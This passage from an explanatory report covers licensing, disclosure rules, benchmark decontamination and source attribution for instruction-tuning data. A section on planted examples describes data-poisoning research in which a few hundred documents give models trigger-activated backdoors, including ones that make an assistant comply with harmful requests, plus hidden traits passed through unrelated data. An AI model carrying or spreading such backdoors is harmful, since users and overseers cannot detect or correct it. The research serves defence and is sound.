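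The 99.8% figure makes sense only if one restricted source marks a whole dataset as restricted, because online encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied more than a trillion of the audit's 2.1 trillion tokens, and Wikipedia's licence allows commercial use. The figure shows how rarely a developer can use a large dataset whole without inheriting some restriction, but not how much of the text is itself restricted. Longpre and colleagues also found that many collections contain commercially usable datasets but lack the published information needed to separate them from the rest.

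Later audits used software to compare labels on a much larger scale. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) covered 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. When developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of cases. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether datasets with a permissive label such as MIT or Apache-2.0 included the licence text. These licences require anyone who passes on the material to keep that text, but it was missing from 96.5% of the datasets.

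In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Among chains with a licence at every step, 15,678 began with share-alike data, but only 739 of those (4.7%) ended in an application with a share-alike licence. Permissive licences were kept in 95.1% of cases. One popular model for comparing sentences has an Apache-2.0 label, although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three are share-alike.

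These numbers are based on licence labels, and a changed label isn't always a breach. Courts have not settled whether a trained model is legally an adaptation of its training data. If it isn't, its developer may be free to choose another licence. The chains also include image datasets, and they cover only the roughly 7% of Hugging Face models whose developers declared their training data. Licensing could be better or worse among the other models.

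### What Rufus-Air inherits

Chang and colleagues document their corpus unusually fully, listing the terms on each of the 17 datasets' pages and what they know about each dataset's origins. They generated none of the responses themselves, but they name at least 13 models that did, including Mixtral, Kimi-K2, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and several versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each contributed to four of the datasets, so a recurring pattern in either model's responses could enter the corpus through any of those four.

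The count of 13 is a minimum, because for five of the datasets the list gives the source of the problems or conversations but doesn't name a model that wrote the responses. One of these, a set of tool-use examples, is based on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. Its page gives an Apache-2.0 licence, and the entry mentions neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's terms.

A single example can have several authors. Nvidia's post-training dataset, another of the 17, takes programming problems from four contest sites, including Codeforces and LeetCode. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions and QwQ-32B wrote critiques of them. A model trained on one of these examples learns from what two other models wrote about a contest author's problem, and the corpus probably doesn't name that author.

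Seven of Rufus-Air's datasets are under Apache-2.0, six under CC BY 4.0 and three under MIT, all of which allow commercial use. The exception is AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, whose page limits it to research even though the model that generated it is under Apache-2.0. Anyone copying Rufus-Air's recipe for a commercial product would have to leave that dataset out or get permission.

Datasets labelled with permissive licences now include long worked solutions and agent data of a kind that hardly existed in 2023, so a company that wants such licences is no longer limited to short answers. But Chang and colleagues copied the terms from the dataset pages, and the audits show how unreliable such pages can be. Their list documents the datasets themselves well, but only partly documents the earlier sources they were built from.

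### Terms that don't fit together

LIMA combines examples from Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Both sources' licences have share-alike conditions, but wikiHow's, CC BY-NC-SA, also forbids commercial use. If a teacher model merged a Stack Exchange answer and a wikiHow article into one response, and the result counted as an adaptation of both, no licence would satisfy both sets of terms. Stack Exchange's licence requires adaptations to allow commercial use, which wikiHow's forbids.

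LIMA mostly avoids this problem because each of its examples comes from a single source. A corpus can be a collection of separate works, each under its own licence, as long as every example stays labelled with its licence. If the source labels are lost, conditions that were manageable can become impossible to follow.

Stack Exchange's conditions also depend on where a developer gets the posts. The company stopped publishing its dumps on the Internet Archive after April 2024. It then began asking downloaders to agree not to use the file to train a large language model, as heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reported. According to its help page, users still have to tick a box agreeing to this. Anyone who passes the file on for such training risks losing access to future dumps.

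The licence inside the file is still CC BY-SA, which allows copying, so volunteers repost each dump. One of these reposts, Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), is on the Internet Archive. People who download it there haven't ticked a box to accept the extra condition, and a participant in the 2025 forum discussion argues that it doesn't apply to them. Another copy, the *Stack Exchange data dump* on Hugging Face, explains the three licence versions in its description but has no machine-readable metadata. Software that reads only the metadata would probably record it as unlicensed.

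In a statement about blocking unknown crawlers, Stack Exchange said it wanted to cut off AI developers that train on its content without attribution. The company does not object to training as such, and Stack Overflow advertises more than 58 million questions and answers as "ideal for LLM training". Two companies may therefore train on identical text under different conditions if one licenses the posts from Stack Overflow and the other downloads a volunteer's copy.

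The official dumps also contain false posts. In 2025, a user found an invented question and answer in each of the three dumps he checked, and others soon found more. The invented answer in the cooking community's dump recommends leaving milk at room temperature for three days as the first step in making cheese. The company confirmed that it had added the posts to discourage reuse. LIMA's filter would reject them because they have a score of 1, but a project that kept every answer would train on them as if community members had written them.

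Medical sources have other restrictions. MedQuAD's creators left the answers from three of its subsets out of the public release because of copyright on pages from MedlinePlus, a US government health site. That probably explains why Med42-v2 includes less than a third of the collection. The rights to exam questions are less clear. Mahari and colleagues noticed that most dataset creators seem to assume they alone own what they publish, even when much of the text belongs to others. A team that collects old exam questions may hold rights in its own annotations but be unable to license the questions.

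AI companies restrict what others may do with their models' output. In 2023, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Publishing a dataset of ChatGPT's answers doesn't clearly break that rule, though it could help others build a competitor. Whether OpenAI could act against someone who only downloaded the dataset depends partly on whether it has any copyright in the output. Mahari and colleagues left these questions open.

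Developers can find it hard to keep such text out of their data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers let closed models such as Claude and GPT plan the work and write the user's side of training conversations, but allowed only open-weight models to write the replies. Their audit still found two places where text from closed models had entered the tuning data. An earlier training stage had also used Tamil versions of Alpaca and Orca, which other people had made with closed models.

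The team released the model under Apache-2.0 because they hold that a model is not a copy or adaptation of the datasets it learned from. They call this "a position, not a settled legal question", and note that it doesn't address conditions on the use of a tool. Some of their training text came from two tools that read scanned pages. Under one tool's licence, a model trained substantially on its output is a derivative, and the other's terms require written permission for such training.

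US courts have given only a partial answer. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court found that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. How a developer obtained a text can therefore matter as much as how the developer used it. Mahari and colleagues argue that fair use is less likely to cover tuning datasets than ordinary web text. Tuning datasets are created to train models, so someone who copies one for training is using it for its original purpose, whereas forum posts are written for other people to read.

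### What the law makes developers disclose

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's template for the summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning.

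However, the template requires a developer to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for that type of content, such as text. The developer can describe the others in general terms. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets, then tunes it on a corpus the size of Rufus-Air's, with 44.5 billion tokens. The whole tuning corpus would make up about 0.4% of the total, so the company wouldn't have to name any of the 17 parts.

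In the template, developers are also asked to name the models that generated synthetic training data, but only for data they made or commissioned. This seems to exclude teacher models inherited through public datasets, as all of Rufus-Air's were. Many companies that tune someone else's model don't have to publish a summary at all, because under the Commission's guidelines the duty normally applies only if the tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

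California's AB 2013 looks more promising for tracing tuning data. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law counts fine-tuning as training, applies to people who substantially modify an existing system, and sets no minimum dataset size. The summary must state the datasets' sources or owners, roughly how many data points they have, whether they contain copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data.

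How much this reveals depends on how developers interpret "high-level". Anthropic's *Model training notice*, for example, groups together datasets that the company buys, those that are openly available, and those obtained through agreements with other organisations. A reader couldn't tell from such a broad description whether a model had learned from wikiHow, medical exams or neither.

A developer that complied with AB 2013 in good faith would name its datasets, which the EU template would usually not lead it to do for a tuning mixture. But neither law requires developers to disclose each dataset's share of the supervised tokens or the original sources of a collection. A company could name Logics-STEM and state its licence correctly without mentioning the physics forum that some of its questions may have come from.

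## Checking what the data contain and which source caused a behaviour

A full list of datasets and licences doesn't show what the examples contain or which of them caused a tuned model's behaviour. Developers can search the text for some kinds of unwanted material, mainly questions from the tests they use to score the model. Tracing a behaviour to its source is harder because it requires more training runs or an estimate of their results.

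### Matching words and matching meanings

Decontamination means removing training examples that overlap with the tests. Without it, a model may score well only because it has memorised the answers. Test questions usually get into a corpus by accident. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections, found that many benchmarks take their questions from the web, that other benchmarks and online quizzes reuse those questions, and that blogs and papers quote them as examples. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, adds that test questions can also enter through synthetic data built from benchmark problems and through public datasets that include them. The models' developers scanned all their data against 208 benchmarks and found the highest rate of matches, 0.026% of documents, in the tuning data for reasoning.

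The usual method is to look for n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or tokens, that a training example shares with a test question. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used sequences of eight tokens. They counted a match if more than half of a test question's tokens lay inside sequences that also appeared in the same training prompt. Take this invented test question, treating each word or number as one token:

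*A farmer has 17 sheep and buys 5 more each month. How many sheep does he have after 8 months?*

The test question has 20 words and 13 eight-word sequences. If a training example is identical except that the farmer starts with 23 sheep, nine of the 13 sequences still match and cover 16 of the 20 words, so the program removes the example. Another training example might read: "Each month a shepherd adds five animals to a flock of seventeen. What size is the flock after eight months?" The program keeps this one because it shares no eight-word sequence with the test question, even though both have the answer 57 and the removed example has a different answer.

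Embeddings can catch rewordings like this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Paraphrases score high, but so do two different problems about sheep. Lambert and colleagues tried embeddings and went back to n-grams because they found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject.

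Their n-gram search led them to remove 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a set of worked mathematics problems, for overlap with the MATH benchmark, and 3.5% of a coding set for overlap with HumanEval. The model's average score fell slightly after these rounds of cleaning, either because it had been relying on memorised questions or because the cleaning had removed some useful training examples.

### What Rufus-Air's screening found

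Chang and colleagues used both methods on Rufus-Air's corpus. For ten benchmarks, they took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test question and dropped a training example if it contained at least half of any question's phrases. For mathematics contests and GPQA, where they thought leaks most likely, they checked every eight-word phrase, searched with embeddings as well, and read the closest matches themselves. They removed these examples:

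| Test | Examples removed |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 3,321 |
| IFBench | 130 |
| HLE-Verified | 57 |
| IFEval | 21 |
| Mathematics contests and GPQA | 658 |
| Total | 4,187 |

The removals total about 0.05% of nine million examples. All 3,321 matches with Terminal-Bench came from one synthetic corpus of command-line tasks, which accounted for nearly four-fifths of the removals.

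Word matching also produced 11,874 false positives for overlap with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. These examples all matched one task because they shared standard code for running tests, so Chang and colleagues judged them harmless and kept them. A fully automatic filter would have discarded all of these, almost three times as many examples as the whole screening removed.

The mathematics and GPQA results show how much word matching can miss. The exhaustive phrase search found 26 pairs of a training example and a test question. Embeddings followed by manual review found another 42, even though most of the 68 pairs were verbatim or lightly reformatted copies. The phrase search may have missed some because small changes in layout or notation broke up the eight-word phrases in mathematics problems. The 68 pairs involved only 58 training examples. Chang and colleagues removed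 those 58 and, to be safe, another 600 borderline cases.

Most of the confirmed pairs came from the 2024 edition of AIME, while the main results use the 2025 and 2026 editions, so these leaks probably had little effect on the published scores. The other benchmarks were checked only with the phrase search. LiveCodeBench, a coding test on which Chang and colleagues also report scores, is not on the list of benchmarks screened for in the tuning corpus. They acknowledge that the screening can't rule out all leakage.

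A small share of the training data can affect a larger share of a test. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search that shortlists examples by two kinds of overlap, one based on embeddings, and then uses a language model to judge each candidate. This process removed 20,671 examples, including 14,793 from the instruction-tuning data. These made up about 0.09% of the post-training data but matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

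### Reworded questions and higher scores

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search for reworded questions. The researchers embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, then had a language model judge the closest matches to two coding benchmarks. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a contest site. None of the standard decontamination methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of these pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

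Their definition of a duplicate is broad enough to include training examples that contain a more general version of the test problem or its key idea. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers write such functions all the time, so a large corpus very likely contains an equivalent.

To see whether such duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. They then repeated the runs with 500 of the examples replaced by reworded questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. The replacements were four versions of each of 125 questions, half of the test. This table gives the advantage of the contaminated models over the clean ones after ten passes through the data, in percentage points:

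| Base model | Questions with reworded copies in training | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The second column is more worrying. Training on half of the test also improved scores on the other half, so a developer can't fix a contaminated score just by leaving out the affected questions. But these results come from ten passes, which is a lot. After five, both Qwen models showed an advantage on the questions without copies, but Olmo 3 did not. Chang and colleagues trained for only three passes.

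Contamination is also hard to distinguish from ordinary practice. In another experiment, training on reworded MBPP problems raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a different coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. That looks more like learning to program than learning a test. After training on reworded MuSR questions, its score on a second test of detective stories stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

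### One question, several collections

The same question can enter a corpus more than once because collections often contain other collections. Lambert and colleagues' preference data, used in a later stage of training, include prompts taken directly from FLAN v2 and others from UltraFeedback, which itself includes prompts from FLAN v2. Comparing only the prompts would catch copies with different answers, which a search for identical examples misses. Lambert and colleagues used this method when they searched for test questions, because dataset builders often regenerate the answers. It would still miss a question that a model had reworded.

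Repeated questions change the mixture in ways its published proportions don't show. A problem included through three sources gets about three times the training of one included once. Copies can also appear in different training stages. Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of MBPP problems in every Olmo 3 dataset they searched, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark the Olmo team used. The team has since fixed this.

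### Planted examples

Unlike the accidental overlaps described so far, data poisoning is the deliberate planting of bad examples in training data. Public sources are exposed to it because anyone can post on a forum or upload a dataset. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

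Poisoning a larger pretraining corpus may not take more documents, so expressing an attack's strength as a percentage of the training data, as researchers used to, can make large corpora look safer than they are. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted the same number of poisoned documents in each corpus. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

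Gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives instruction tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some evidence from a different attack, in which planted discussions make a model favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The percentage of bad data does seem to affect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's errors on clean text grow with the share of corrupted tokens, roughly as a power law.

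For instruction tuning, Souly and colleagues ran separate experiments on backdoors that made a finished assistant comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference with either Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also cite a 2023 study in which about 100 planted examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

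Reading samples of the data is unlikely to reveal a small number of planted examples. If a corpus of nine million examples had 250 planted ones, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have less than a 3% chance of seeing any of them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer might read a bad example without recognising it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Researchers first give a teacher model a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it to love cats. The teacher then responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. A student model tuned on those responses can pick up the trait and name cats as its favourite animal, although the training data never mentioned them.

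The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. This limits the danger for a public mixture, whose responses usually come from many unrelated teachers, but developers often tune a model on its own outputs or those of a closely related model. A shared origin may also matter less than it first seemed, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* cites a 2026 finding that traits can pass between different models if the requests cover a broad range of subjects.

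Later work has partly explained the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those positions from the loss mostly stops the transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may become more likely to express both the teacher's trait and related ones.

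Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to the use of LoRA. The paper also notes that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues tuned through OpenAI's service without knowing what method the service used.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) suggests that checking sources one at a time may be unreliable. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the same model tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy tuned on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

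They think this happens because the first dataset always pairs the name with number lists. The model can therefore link German to the task of continuing a list, which has no effect when someone asks for a story. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, so the model can link the trait only to the name. Clean data strengthened the effect most when they closely matched the planted examples in task and format. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect by themselves and partly weakened it.

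The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. When Clarke and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 obsolete bird names requested by a user called Michael, 8.1% of its answers to prompts with that name took on a 19th-century persona. When they added 20,000 modern bird names for other users, the figure rose to 71.9%. These cases were deliberately constructed with a perfectly consistent trigger, and nobody has shown the effect occurring by accident in a public mixture. But sources often have a consistent marker, such as "What is (are)" in MedQuAD's questions, and a mixture often has similar data without that marker.

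### Retraining without a source

Examining a source's content can't fully reveal its effect on a model, so the most direct check is to retrain without that source and compare the two models. Lambert and colleagues did this with four groups of data in Tülu 3, as described earlier. The comparison provides evidence of cause and effect, and the method works for any behaviour a developer can measure, including refusals and misconduct.

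Retraining a model without each source in turn takes a lot of compute. Tuning the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 64 GPUs for 50 hours, or 3,200 GPU-hours. Leaving out each of 17 sources in turn would take 54,400 GPU-hours at that size, or about 3,300 for the 8-billion-parameter model. These figures assume one run per source, which would reveal only large effects because the larger model's scores vary so much between random seeds.

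Removal can also give the wrong impression when sources overlap. Suppose that sources A and B contain mostly the same mathematics problems with different solutions, and that C contains conversations. These are invented scores on a mathematics test:

| Training data | Score | Loss compared with all three |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | – |
| B and C | 59 | 1 |
| A and C | 59 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 20 |

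A developer who removed one source at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters much, because the remaining source makes up for the missing one. If the developer then dropped both to save computation, the score would fall by 20 points.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the model needed both the planted lists and the clean ones to develop the backdoor. Removing either set would stop the German answers, so by this method the harmless lists would appear as responsible as the planted ones. The method shows whether a behaviour depends on a source in this particular mixture, but the behaviour may not have come from that source.

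### Fitting a model to many runs

Testing many combinations of sources gives a fuller picture. Siboni and Rostami did this with a linear formula that gives each source one fixed effect. Fitted to the four invented scores above, with $z_A$ and $z_B$ equal to 1 when the source is present, such a formula is

$$\text{score} = 44.5 + 10\,z_A + 10\,z_B$$

This correctly predicts a loss of 20 points from removing both sources. But it predicts a loss of 10 from removing A alone, when the real loss is 1. The figure of 10 is an average, because adding A gains 19 points when B is absent and 1 when B is present. Adding a term for the overlap fits all four scores exactly:

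$$\text{score} = 40 + 19\,z_A + 19\,z_B - 18\,z_A z_B$$

The negative last term shows that the sources largely duplicate each other. The term would be positive for a pair like Clarke and colleagues' planted and clean lists.

Estimating these terms takes many training runs. With 17 sources there are 136 pairs, so a formula that includes every pair has 154 coefficients and needs at least 154 runs, plus more to allow for noise. Doing 154 full-size runs of the smaller Tülu 3 model would take about 30,000 GPU-hours. Small models and short runs, like Siboni and Rostami's, need much less compute, but the pattern they show may not carry over to the real model and data.

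The same idea can work for single examples instead of whole sources. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes datamodels, which predict a model's results from which examples were in its training set. Fitting a datamodel normally requires training repeatedly on different selections of examples. A later method simulates those runs with much less compute.

### Estimating influence from gradients

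LESS itself avoids the repeated runs. Xia and colleagues designed it to pick useful examples from a large pool, but its score is also an estimate of how much each example contributes to a chosen skill. The starting point is the approximation behind FastMix, applied to one example at a time. If the model takes a small training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, its loss on a target example $z'$ changes by about

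$$\ell(z'; \theta_{t+1}) - \ell(z'; \theta_t) \approx -\eta\; \nabla \ell(z; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(z'; \theta_t)$$

Again, a positive dot product means that the step helps. Summing over the $N$ passes in which the model trains on $z$ gives an estimate of the example's total influence.

The formula assumes the simplest kind of optimiser. Instruction tuning normally uses Adam, which rescales each step, so Xia and colleagues replaced the gradient of the training example with $\Gamma(z, \theta)$, the direction in which Adam would actually move the weights. They also replaced the dot product with a cosine:

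$$\mathrm{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i),\; \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model after pass $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that pass.

Using the cosine instead of the dot product corrects a bias towards short responses. The gradient for a response is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel when they point in different directions, so long responses tend to have small gradients. Suppose the target's gradient has length 1. A one-word answer whose gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the target has a dot product of 2. A long explanation whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 has a dot product of 0.8. The dot product therefore ranks the one-word answer higher, even though the explanation's gradient is closer in direction to the target's.

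Xia and colleagues tested both versions by selecting 5% of about 270,000 examples from Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant, and tuning Llama 2 7B on the selection. Each cell gives the score on the target test, followed by the average length of the selected examples:

| Target test | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDi QA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
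| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

With the dot product, the method chose very short examples for every test and did worse than random selection on two of the tests. With cosine similarity, it still chose short examples for MMLU, whose answers are single letters, but much longer ones for BBH, which needs written-out reasoning.

The correction works well for choosing data, but it makes the score less suitable for explaining what happened in a finished run. If each response's loss is averaged over its tokens, as in LESS, a short response can move the weights further in one step than a long one. The cosine discards this difference because it measures only whether an example pushed the model in the right direction, not how far.

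To calculate the scores, Xia and colleagues first tune the model on a random 5% of the data for four passes, using LoRA, and save a copy after each pass. They then use each copy to calculate a gradient for every training example, and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. A few target examples are enough to rank the whole pool. Calculating the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU, and storing them took 17.7 GB. Ranking the pool for a new target then took less than a minute. Computing time grows with the number of examples, so a pool the size of Rufus-Air's would take about 1,600 GPU-hours if its examples had the same average length. The actual figure would be considerably higher because Rufus-Air's responses are long.

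The rankings can reflect more than shared vocabulary. For a Bengali question about a passage, simpler methods selected unrelated Bengali tasks, such as classifying hateful posts, while LESS selected an English question to be answered from a passage. LESS drew mainly on Flan V2 for MMLU, Dolly for TyDi QA and CoT for BBH. Training on the selected 5% beat training on the full pool in five of nine comparisons, which is good indirect evidence that the scores are meaningful.

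The estimate is not direct evidence about causes, because it describes single small training steps, not what would have happened without the example. It also measures the loss on target responses, which doesn't always track accuracy. Xia and colleagues found no pattern in the examples with negative scores that would explain why they should do harm. The usefulness of the selected examples also depends on the model used to select them. Examples selected with small Pythia models were no better than random ones for Llama 2, although examples selected with Llama 2 worked well for Mistral.

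LESS also handles overlapping sources badly, but its error is in the opposite direction from removal's. It gives identical examples identical scores and treats their benefits as additive. In the invented case, it would rank both A and B as highly valuable without showing that one is nearly redundant.

To investigate why a model gives bad dosage advice, for instance, a developer could score the training examples against some of its bad answers, then retrain the model without the highest-scoring ones. Scoring takes less compute, so it can narrow down the possible causes before retraining tests them. The developer would also have to remove equivalent examples from every other source, because the remaining copies could hide the effect. Finding those copies depends on the same matching methods that miss most reworded test questions.
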